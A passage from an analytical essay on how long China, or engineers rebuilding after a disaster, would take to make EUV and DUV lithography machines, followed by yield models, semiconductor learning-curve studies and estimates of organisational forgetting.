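Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The team salvages some from older ASML machines and uses secondhand markets and intermediaries to buy others made by ASML's suppliers. It also uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics, since China cannot get mirrors like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

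In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to Gore-Langton in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). The company's list shows 314 EUV machines running worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). If Lutnick was right, China's slow progress would be worse news for a rebuilder, because Chinese engineers would have had a working machine to study.

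China's programme took about six years to build a machine that makes light, while the American laboratories of the 1990s built a complete test machine that printed patterns within four years of getting proper funding. The two are hard to compare because the American machine had much simpler mirrors and a very dim source. The next step is easier to compare. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, and one of them printed full-sized test chips in 2008. People close to the Chinese project expect that step to take five years, more than twice as long.

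Secrecy may account for some of this. Recruits work under false names, and the project keeps teams from knowing what the others are doing. Engineers rebuilding after a disaster could share their work freely. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes involving thousands of engineers. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

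### A light source and the first immersion machines

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a two-year-old company with roots in Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. It produces more than 15 watts, and the company says 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) notes that ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018.

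The real gap is probably larger than the one between 15 and 250 watts. The company's source has a 1,000-watt laser and turns a little over 2 per cent of its energy into EUV light, or about 20 watts. The 15 watts is therefore probably the light available near the plasma, whereas ASML's 250 watts is the light that enters the scanner. In ASML's machines, about a fifth of the usable light reaches the scanner. At the same fraction, the Chinese source would deliver about 3 watts, which is between the power of ASML's 2010 and 2011 sources.

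The efficiency of Langdao's light source is more impressive. ASML's first sources converted only 0.8 per cent of the laser energy and took until about 2013 to reach 2.5 per cent, so Langdao seems to have skipped the inefficient early designs. It still needs a laser about 20 times as powerful, and mirrors and droplets that can withstand it. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports the company's figure of more than 100 hours of continuous running. Exhibition staff thought mass production was three to five years away. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that a scanner needs more than a light source.

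Chinese announcements of this kind have a poor record. In Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said that China had attracted attention with a DUV machine some years earlier, but that he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, local governments, universities and companies have an incentive to announce good news because it helps them compete for Beijing's money and attention. Exaggeration is less of a concern with the Shenzhen prototype because its builders were trying to hide it.

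China is much further along with immersion DUV. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion machines and planned to make about five that year and about 20 in 2027, according to Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Most components are Chinese, but some critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries from local suppliers have held back output, according to a summary on Slashdot. Even at 20 a year, Aishengna would take about nine years to match the roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported from 2021 to 2024.

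How long this took depends on the company. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state chose to develop DUV machines, opened in 2002 and has never sold advanced ones in quantity. Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, opened in 2022, and SMIC was testing its prototype by 2025. Aishengna has absorbed teams from both. A well-funded newcomer with ASML machines to study thus seems to have reached first production in about four years, though it could draw on two decades of work at SMEE and elsewhere.

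### A forecast built on ASML's history

In June 2026 Low, Turner and Dean published a forecast for the AI Futures Project of when China will have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use, rather than just printing a few chips in a laboratory. The forecast covers immersion DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips and EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips.

Both methods add an interval from the history of lithography to a date in China's development of it. The industry method counts the interval from the year work on the technology began. The product method starts from the old ASML machine most similar to China's best one, and adds the time it took to get from that machine to the milestone.

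| Machine and method | Chinese starting date | Interval added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry | 2002: SMEE opens | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, industry | 2011: SMEE's first DUV machine | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 2025: prototype like ASML's of 2007 | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, product | 2025: the same prototype | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2036 |
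| EUV, industry | 2015: national plan names EUV as a goal | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 2021: serious development starts | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 2025: prototype like ASML's of 2008 | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 2025: prototype like ASML's of 2006 | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2039 |

For immersion DUV, the industry intervals start with the first DUV machine of any kind (Nikon's, in 1988) or with ASML's first (in 1991), and both product intervals start in 2007. The DUV intervals end in 2018, when TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips, or, in one case, in 2015, when ASML shipped a machine capable of making them. The EUV intervals run from the founding of EUV LLC, or from ASML's demonstration machines, to TSMC's first 5-nanometre chips in 2020.

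The paper concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then be adjusted from there. It also concludes that anyone who expects either in the 2020s needs a strong argument.

The two methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both assume that China will repeat the pace of one successful company. A reader of the forecast objected in the comments (AI Futures Project) that a single example can't set an upper limit on how long it will take, and that China might never succeed. That seems too pessimistic given the light source and the prototype. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was undoubtedly feasible and only the timing was in question.

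The methods also imply very different speeds. If serious work began in 2021 and produced the equivalent of a 2006 or 2008 machine by 2025, China made the same progress in four years that ASML made in the nine to eleven years after 1997. At that rate, it would reach the milestone between 2029 and 2031. If work began in 2019, as Reuters reports, the same calculation gives 2032 to 2034. China has moved at about ASML's speed only if work began in 2015.

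China probably can't keep up the faster rates. Copying helps most at the beginning, when engineers are choosing a fuel or a laser and can build with other companies' parts. Later they have to make their own mirrors to the same standard and run machines in a fab until the faults show up. Both take time, even when the engineers know the goal.

Another reader suggested using ASML's records to estimate how much time China saves by skipping dead ends. According to the breakdown of the 33 years in the account of EUV's first development, dead ends and waiting for money or customers took up about four of the years between 2006 and 2019. Without those four years, going from prototype to commercial production would take roughly eight to ten years instead of 12 to 14. China would then reach its EUV milestone between 2033 and 2035, or 14 to 16 years after it started in 2019.

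### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Low, Turner and Dean list several advantages that ASML never had. China can read decades of published research, hire ASML's people, steal ASML's secrets and dismantle imported DUV machines. Coding agents can already help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine. The third phase of China's main chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography among its targets. Chinese suppliers can also spend on EUV without needing to expect a profit.

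Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. The $48 billion is more than twice what the whole industry had put into EUV by 2014, but the prototype's mirrors are still inadequate, so a lack of money is evidently not the obstacle. CSIS argues that China spreads its research funding over many overlapping projects and keeps some of them going for political reasons after they have failed technically.

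China's main disadvantage is its supplier base. Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university laboratories. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV photoresist, and even for DUV they supply less than 1 per cent of the country's photoresist. China has done better with other tools. James reports strong sales of Chinese etching and deposition equipment, while lithography remains at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

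Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to try domestic machines. An ASML machine gives them better yield and more wafers an hour, so they have no commercial reason to choose anything else while they can get one. SMEE built a 90-nanometre DUV prototype in 2011 but has sold hardly any machines since. ASML had far better partners in TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Fabs like SMIC have less experience, and their engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a bad wafer.

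EUV light could also be made with particle accelerators. A group at Tsinghua University wants to use one, and has reportedly received money for a test site. The American company xLight is developing a different type of accelerator to supply light to ASML's scanners. Both projects are at an early stage, and neither would remove the need for mirrors, masks and moving stages.

### Has the forecast already failed?

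The news about Aishengna came a month after the forecast. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as an embarrassment to analysts who had expected Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day.

The forecast needs only a small correction. It was based on Yuliangsheng's target of mass production in 2027 and the expectation that its machine would resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. ASML then took six years to ship a machine capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC sold its first 7-nanometre chips three years later. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as ASML's of 2009, the same intervals give a 7-nanometre-capable machine in 2032 and chips in 2035, one year earlier than the forecast's 2033 and 2036. The JP Morgan analysts whom Potkin quotes made a similar point, that a handful of machines does not show that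 a fab could rely on them over thousands of wafers.

UBS is more optimistic about immersion DUV. In 2026 its analysts expected China to reach high-volume manufacturing of these machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They may mean machines good enough for 28-nanometre chips, an easier target than 7 nanometres.

On EUV, UBS agrees with the slower forecasts. It judged from patents on lasers and light sources that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before mass production, and expected no viable alternative to ASML's machines within a decade. Counting from 2026, ASML's pace would put Chinese mass production in 2041. Patents are a questionable guide, since a secret project has good reason not to publish them. Langdao's light source looks more like ASML's from 2010 or 2011, which suggests that UBS placed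 China several years too far back on at least this component.

### What the other forecasters mean

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China's advanced chip technology was still 10 to 15 years behind because the country lacked EUV, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He had given the same range two years earlier, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China’s Chip-Making to Lag* (2024). If he means that China needs 10 to 15 more years, it will catch up between 2036 and 2041. If he means that China reaches each stage 10 to 15 years after the leaders, it would start 5-nanometre EUV production between 2030 and 2035, since TSMC started in 2020.

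Frank Rohmund, who runs the chip-optics business at Zeiss, called 15 years a reasonable estimate for China to develop an EUV machine, but said it was hard to judge how fast China was moving, according to Kwon (권) in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (2026). Both men's companies would lose sales under stricter export controls, and both men argue that these would only make China innovate faster. A long estimate suits them because it implies that the present controls are enough.

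Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. If China built a machine like ASML's first pre-production model of 2010 in 2030, and then progressed at ASML's pace, it would reach 5-nanometre production in 2040. Patel's prediction may therefore be consistent with the forecast.

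Crowd forecasts have the same difficulty. In 2025 the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected China to make an EUV machine by November 2027 (*When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?*, 2023). The question requires a "fully functional" machine, but a single prototype might qualify. On another question, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance, but a company can market a machine that no fab would use in production.

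*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, from the research organisation RAND, compares crowdsourced forecasts with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. Low, Turner and Dean find RAND's crowdsourced forecasts useful, but sensitive to wording and supported by too few reasons that others could check.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
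|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Metaculus median, 2025 | "Fully functional" EUV machine | November 2027 |
| Patel, 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, 2026 | Viable alternative to ASML's EUV | Not before about 2036 |
| Low, Turner and Dean, 2026 | EUV in large-scale use for 5-nanometre chips | 2037 to 2044 |
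| Rohmund, 2026 | Chinese EUV machine | About 2041 |

The early dates in the table are mostly for first machines or first chips, and the late ones are mostly for commercial production. A forecast of a prototype by 2030 is therefore consistent with a forecast of no useful quantity of chips before the late 2030s.

### From China's position to a rebuilder's

Engineers rebuilding after a loss of fabs and toolmakers would have some advantages over China. If ASML's records survived, they would have complete drawings, software and test results, while China has only what it has stolen or inferred. They could hire thousands of people who had built or serviced EUV machines, whereas China has had to recruit former employees a few at a time. Surviving suppliers could sell them parts openly. This would matter most for the mirrors, which are China's worst problem, because a team with Zeiss's people and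 polishing machines would not have the same difficulty making them.

Rebuilders would also have willing customers, because chipmakers that could no longer buy ASML's machines would have strong reason to test a slow and unreliable replacement. SMEE's two decades of weak sales are therefore a poor guide to how long a rebuilder would need to produce immersion DUV machines. Nikon, which had 1.3 per cent of the immersion market in 2024, might also survive and expand.

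In other ways China is better off than rebuilders might be, because its engineers can take apart ASML machines and reuse the parts. The prototype depended on this. If the disaster destroyed the EUV machines along with the fabs, rebuilders would have no working components to use while they learned to make their own, and no old mirrors to compare with new ones. Complete records would make up for much of this if somebody could interpret them.

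China also has a large industrial economy and can still buy much of what it needs abroad, including Japanese parts for its DUV machines. After a worldwide disaster, the makers of precision bearings, vacuum pumps and special glass might be gone or busy with more urgent work. Governments might also have less money, and need more of it for repairs. A loss confined to the chip industry would leave most of these suppliers and public funds intact.

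China and the rebuilders would both need somewhere to test their machines. China can run real wafers on experimental equipment at SMIC and other fabs. Rebuilders could do the same in surviving older fabs, but if those were gone too, they would have to restore one before they could find many of the faults in a new machine.

If rebuilders kept most of ASML's staff and records and a functioning economy, they should need less time than the 14 to 16 years estimated for China, probably by several years, because they would know how to make the parts that China is still learning to make. If most of the experienced people had died, newcomers would be worse off than the Chinese team, which had ASML veterans to guide it and ASML parts to copy. For these newcomers, 14 to 16 years seems too short. Adding the six years China took to build a prototype to the 12 to 14 years ASML took from a similar machine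 gives 18 to 20 years, and China had the veterans' help during its six.

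## Statistical studies of yield learning and forgetting

According to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), as much as 90 per cent of a fab's output may be faulty early in a chip's production, and experience can bring this below 10 per cent. The paper cites an estimate that American and Japanese companies started making one early memory chip in 1978 with a yield of about 2 per cent. By 1982 the Japanese companies had reached 39 per cent and the Americans 26 per cent.

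C.C. Wei allows one or two years for a ramp, and most of that time is spent on yield learning. This could take longer after a disaster, because the engineers might not have worked on a running production line for years.

### Why early yields are low

Some chips fail because a particle or a flake of film lands in the wrong place, and others because a setting is slightly wrong, which can make wires too thin near the edge of every wafer. A new line has many faults of both kinds because nobody has yet fitted the process recipe to its machines. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, explain that many steps rest on art and know-how rather than science, and that engineers cannot easily repeat them on different equipment or in another building.

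Line yield is the share of wafers that survive the whole process, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests. If 90 per cent of wafers survive and half the chips on them work, the fab gets 45 per cent of the chips it started. Fabs sometimes scrap doubtful wafers early, which lowers line yield but saves machine time.

The simplest formula for die yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres and the defect density is D, the average chip has AD fatal defects. The Poisson distribution then gives the share of chips with none:

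Y = exp(−AD).

A large AI chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. At a density of 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, it has four on average and a yield of about 2 per cent. At 0.1 the yield is about 45 per cent. A chip of 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, would yield about 61 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.1. A fab at the higher density could therefore have a good business in phone chips while making almost no working AI chips.

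Real defects tend to cluster, because a dirty machine or a bad wafer produces many at once. Clustering raises the yield, since several defects often hit a chip that one of them would have ruined anyway. Murphy's model, from the 1960s, allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place around its average:

Y = ((1 − exp(−AD)) / AD)².

The negative binomial model adds a number, α, that engineers fit to their own data:

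Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α).

A small α means strong clustering, and a very large one gives the Poisson formula again. The table uses α = 2.

| Chip area and defect density | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm², D = 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| 8 cm², D = 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 51% |
| 1 cm², D = 0.5 | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| 1 cm², D = 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The Poisson and negative binomial formulas predict nearly the same yield for small chips or clean fabs. For a large chip in a new fab, a wafer with room for 60 chips gives one good chip under the Poisson formula and six or seven under the negative binomial. A forecast of the first AI chips from a rebuilt fab is therefore quite sensitive to the choice of formula, which nobody could check until the fab was running.

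Designers can also make chips that work despite a defect. Nvidia, for example, sells AI chips with some of their processing units switched off. If a chip could tolerate one defect anywhere on its surface, the Poisson yield would be exp(−AD)(1 + AD). For the 8-square-centimetre chip, this would raise the yield from 2 to 9 per cent at the higher defect density and from 45 to 81 per cent at the lower one. The true gain is smaller because no real chip can tolerate a defect anywhere, but a rebuilder who wanted AI chips early would use spare units or smaller chips.

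### The learning cycle

Engineers raise yield by repeatedly running wafers, testing the chips, tracing the failures to a step, and changing that step. The next run shows whether the change helped. Appleyard and colleagues note that finding the cause takes considerable time and effort, because so many steps in a process could have caused the failure.

Each learning cycle takes at least as long as processing a wafer. If that takes three months, engineers can complete at most four cycles a year, or three if it takes four months. This limit applies only to faults that can't be detected until the chip is finished, since engineers can find the others sooner by testing short stretches of the process.

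Suppose the fab starts at a defect density of 0.5 and each three-month cycle removes a fifth of the remaining defects. After a year the density is about 0.2, which gives a Poisson yield of 19 per cent for the large AI chip and 81 per cent for the small one. After two years the large chip's yield is 51 per cent. If each cycle removed two fifths of the defects instead, the density would fall to 0.1 in nine or ten months rather than nearly two years. How much the engineers learn from each run matters most, and that depends on their measuring instruments and experience.

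Wafers spend some of the three months waiting. Many machines process wafers in batches, so 25 wafers may queue for a lithography machine that exposes them one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reports that Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, thinks handling wafers singly at every step would shorten production time significantly but make the machines less efficient. TSMC does not seem to plan this. A rebuilder might choose it, because in a new fab's first year the information from a wafer may be worth more than the chips on it. But toolmakers would have to supply suitable machines, and after a disaster they would already be busy making the usual ones.

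### How much companies learn from output

Economists usually measure learning by the change in cost when a company's cumulative output doubles. They fit a curve in which the cost of a chip is proportional to E^(−b), where E is experience, normally the number of chips made so far. Each doubling of E then multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The chip industry's traditional figure is a fall of 28 per cent per doubling. It comes from American prices and output from 1964 to 1975, and those prices may have fallen because of growing competition as well as learning.

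Irwin and Klenow had much better data, covering quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992 and seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The companies' costs were secret, so they inferred them from the market price, each company's market share and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. They found that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, with estimates for individual chips between 10 and 27 per cent. At 20 per cent, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, reduce the cost to about a ninth of its starting level.

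Their more useful result for a rebuilder is about learning from others. They defined a company's experience as

E = own output + α × (other output in the same country) + γ × (output in other countries)

This α is unrelated to the one in the yield formula. Both α and γ would be zero if companies learned only from themselves, and one if they learned equally from everybody. Their averages were 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's, whether or not the rival was in the same country. But a company's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so most companies learned more in total from their rivals than from themselves.

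This is encouraging for a regional loss. On a 20 per cent learning curve, a newcomer that had made no chips but got 30 per cent of the benefit of the industry's past output would start with costs only about 47 per cent above those of a company that had made all those chips itself. That gap seems far too low for a 2-nanometre chip, partly because Irwin and Klenow could not see how the knowledge spread. It may have moved with engineers who changed jobs, or through joint ventures and informal conversations. If the engineers were dead, much of that learning would stop. Every company in the sample could also already make memory chips, so none was starting from scratch, as a newcomer would be after a disaster.

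Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning did pass between generations throughout for EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Both studies found that companies learn mostly from their own production, and that it hardly matters whether the rivals they learn from are domestic or foreign.

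If Irwin and Klenow are right about generations, chipmakers already restart most of their learning every few years and complete it in an ordinary ramp. Losing all experience with one process would then set a company back about as much as a normal change of generation. But their method measures only how a company's costs fall from their starting point as it produces more. A separate constant for each company sets that starting point and reflects the company's general skill and past research. An organisation that lost its laboratories and senior engineers would lose that skill and research too, and the learning rate doesn't measure how much worse its starting point would be.

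The evidence is also old and comes from memory chips. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a set of lecture slides, describes Irwin and Klenow's paper as the last rigorous evidence on learning by doing in the industry. That description is slightly unfair to Gruber's work, but the slides are right that the industry has changed significantly since then. In 1996 Appleyard and colleagues described processes with more than a hundred principal steps and hundreds of operations. Tom's Hardware reports that a modern process has about 5,000 steps.

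### Learning takes engineers, not just wafers

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, analysed how new processes entered fabs and how yields then improved. They concluded that the learning curve results from deliberate work to raise yields, and is not an automatic result of production, as a curve relating cost to output suggests. Two fabs with the same output could learn at very different speeds if one had more engineers looking for defects.

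If these studies are right, a rebuilder would not have to make millions of bad chips before making good ones. Many engineers with excellent instruments on a small line might improve yields faster than a large line without them. After a disaster, progress would then be limited by a shortage of people who can work out why a chip failed, rather than by a shortage of wafers.

Hatch and Mowery also found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process, so the company in effect loses it when the process moves to a production fab. Companies did better when they had a dedicated process development facility close to the production fab and used the same equipment in both. A replacement fab built after a disaster might have none of these advantages, because the development fab might be gone and engineers would be starting the process from records, on a newer version of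 the machines. The finding suggests that this would lengthen the rebuild but doesn't show by how many months. Individual transfers are a better guide to that.

Introducing new processes also slowed the improvement of old ones, because engineers left to debug the new ones. A world trying to start ten fabs at once could face the same problem. But TSMC's recent experience suggests that ramping up several fabs together may speed up learning. Tom's Hardware reports that the company plans to start mass production of its 2-nanometre process at five fab phases (separately built sections of a fab site) within the first year, all under one manufacturing-control system. Each phase adds to the data on defects, and engineers can apply a fix found in one phase to the others. TSMC says that moving this process between sites has been 20 per cent faster than with its 3-nanometre process.

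Both can be true, because the same solutions apply to five copies of one process, while five different processes have only their engineers in common. A rebuilding effort would probably do better to copy one process many times than to let each company revive its own.

Macher and Mowery's *Managing Learning by Doing* (2003) links faster learning to problem-solving teams that combine different specialisms and to computer systems that collect data from the line. Mowery also told a workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), that significant advances in chip manufacturing go together with the use of computing. Backups of this kind of software can survive a disaster, but the teams would be harder to reassemble. The software has also improved a great deal since 2003. TSMC now uses AI to compare and adjust machine settings, which it says has cut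 the time needed to validate new tools for volume production by more than 20 per cent.

### How fast yields rise in a normal ramp

TSMC occasionally publishes its defect densities. Its 7-nanometre process reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* (2020). At that density, the Poisson yield is 91 per cent for the small chip but only 49 per cent for the large one. When the article appeared, TSMC's 5-nanometre process was at 0.10 to 0.11, lower than the 7-nanometre process had been at the same stage.

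TSMC's newest process has continued this trend. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) reports that two quarters before mass production, the 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than the 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes had at the same stage, even though it was the company's first to use a new transistor design. So TSMC has become better at learning while the task has become harder. This is some evidence against the weak carry-over of learning between generations that Irwin and Klenow found in memory chips, although better machines may explain part of it.

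These figures make a ramp look short because they start late. By the time volume production begins, engineers have spent years developing the process and have removed most of the defects. A rebuilder with good records would skip some of that work but would still have to reduce the replacement line's defect density to the level at which TSMC's published curves begin.

Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, has ramped up more slowly. In late 2025 an Intel executive said that yields in a new ramp improve by about 7 per cent a month on average across the industry, and that 18A was now improving at that rate, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*. If this means seven percentage points, yield rises from 10 to 80 per cent in ten months. If it means that each month's yield is 7 per cent higher than the last,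 the same rise takes about two and a half years. Wei's estimate of one to two years for a ramp lies between the two.

Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in October 2025 that 18A yields were good enough to ship the first product but too low for normal profit margins, according to a report on the industry forum SemiWiki. He expected them to reach the company's cost target by the end of 2026. Intel (2026) told investors in July 2026 that yields were still ahead of expectations. Even so, with its staff, machines and development fab intact, Intel needed about a year to go from making chips it could sell to making them at a normal profit. A government that needed AI chips after a disaster could avoid that wait by paying more for them.

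### A model of forgetting

Learning curves assume that experience only accumulates. Studies of organisational forgetting let some of it disappear every month:

experience next month = (1 − δ) × experience this month + this month's output,

where δ is the share that an organisation forgets each month. The cost still falls as experience rises, along the same kind of curve as before.

If a fab finishes 100 batches of wafers a month and loses 5 per cent of its accumulated experience to forgetting each month, its experience levels off at 100/0.05, or 2,000 batches, where monthly losses equal monthly gains. If production then stops for a year, 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, of that experience remains, equivalent to about 1,080 batches. On a 20 per cent learning curve, the first chips after the restart would cost about 22 per cent more than the last ones before it. If the cost of processing a wafer is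 unchanged, that corresponds to a fall in yield from 80 to 66 per cent.

Researchers have estimated δ from wartime shipyards and from airliners, not from fabs. During the Second World War, American yards built many Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, and the labour needed for each fell about eightfold as the yards gained experience. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the physicist César Hidalgo's work, quotes his summary of the later research, in which Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept only 3 to 14 per cent.

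Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. Without that adjustment, a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship looks as if it has forgotten something. He found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary, which deserves less weight than Thompson's own wording, gives the result as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years.

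Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, which took more labour to build after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 per cent of its experience a month, or 39 per cent a year.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Two of them had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at the planemaker McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes their evidence. They looked first at strikes, when supervisors took the workers' places on the line. At both companies, costs were slightly higher just before and after a strike and then quickly returned to normal. They then built a model that included strikes, shortages of parts, and airliners grounded for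 maintenance, whose owners could demand parts from unfinished planes. The model followed the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting.

Their case is weaker for the L-1011, because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure. The strikes are also a mild test of forgetting, since managers kept building aircraft throughout. If every leading-edge fab were gone, managers and technicians would all go without practice at once. Despite these limits, the criticism is convincing, and together with Thompson's work it makes the high estimates from 1990 hard to believe.

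| Study | Forgotten each month | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships, high | 25% | 3% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Argote and colleagues, ships, low | 15% | 14% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Thompson, ships, high (Hidalgo's figure) | 6% | 48% | 2% | Almost none |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Thompson, ships, low (Hidalgo's figure) | 3% | 69% | 16% | 3% |
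| Thompson, ships, if forgetting is zero | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### A pause of one, five or ten years

The next table continues the example of the fab that forgets 5 per cent a month, a rate in the upper half of Hidalgo's range for Thompson. The last column assumes that the fab restarts at its old rate of production.

| Pause | Experience left | Cost per good chip, compared with before | Yield, if it was 80% before | Time to get within 10% of the old cost |
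|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 1.2 times | 66% | 11 months |
| 5 years | 5% | 2.7 times | 30% | 26 months |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 7.3 times | 11% | 27 months |

Recovering from ten years of forgetting takes barely longer than recovering from five, because an organisation can't forget more than it once learned. At worst, it has to repeat the whole learning curve, which on these assumptions takes a little over two years. In the emergency construction schedule, replacing the 12-month ramp with one of 27 months would delay full output by 15 months, from month 36 to month 51.

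In this model, a higher rate of forgetting would even make recovery faster, because a fab that forgets quickly relied only on its recent experience, which it can soon replace. This is a reason to treat the exact number of months as a rough estimate.

The calculation also assumes that a restarted fab can run at full speed from the first day, with engineers who know how to look for defects. That is plausible after a one-year pause, because most of the engineers would still be in the industry or easy to recall. If they had died, their knowledge would be lost suddenly instead of gradually, and newcomers would have no teachers. The model's estimate for newcomers is 27 months, the same as for a company returning after ten years. That can't be right, because it treats people who have never seen a fab as if they were only out of practice.

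None of the studies observed an interruption close to five years long. The shipyards and aircraft factories mostly slowed down or stopped briefly, and the researchers inferred a monthly rate of forgetting from the change in costs. Compounding that rate over ten years magnifies small errors in it. At 3 per cent a month, a chip would cost about three times as much after ten years as before, and at 6 per cent about eleven times as much. Controlled experiments don't help much here. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of people who learned to assemble a mechanical apparatus, the longest gap was 114 days, and ten years is 32 times as long.

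The assumption that experience fades at a constant rate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Experience held by people fades faster than experience built into machines and software, as discussed in the essay on Hidalgo. Suppose half of a fab's experience is in records and programs that do not decay, and the other half fades at 5 per cent a month. After ten years, about half of the total is left, and chips cost 25 per cent more instead of seven times as much. This result depends on people still being able to read the records and run the old programs, which is not a safe assumption because the industry relies on software as old as Windows XP.

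Continued production on a small scale would help almost as much. A company that maintained a tenth of its former output would in the long run keep a tenth of its experience, and its costs would roughly double. The surviving 7-nanometre fabs could preserve many of the skills involved in this way, but not those specific to EUV.

The industry would lose expertise to retirement as well as to forgetting. If careers last 40 years and the workforce is evenly spread in age, a quarter of the people who ran the old fabs would have retired by the time a new one opened ten years later, and they would be the most experienced.

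## Cases of moving a chip process to a new site or company

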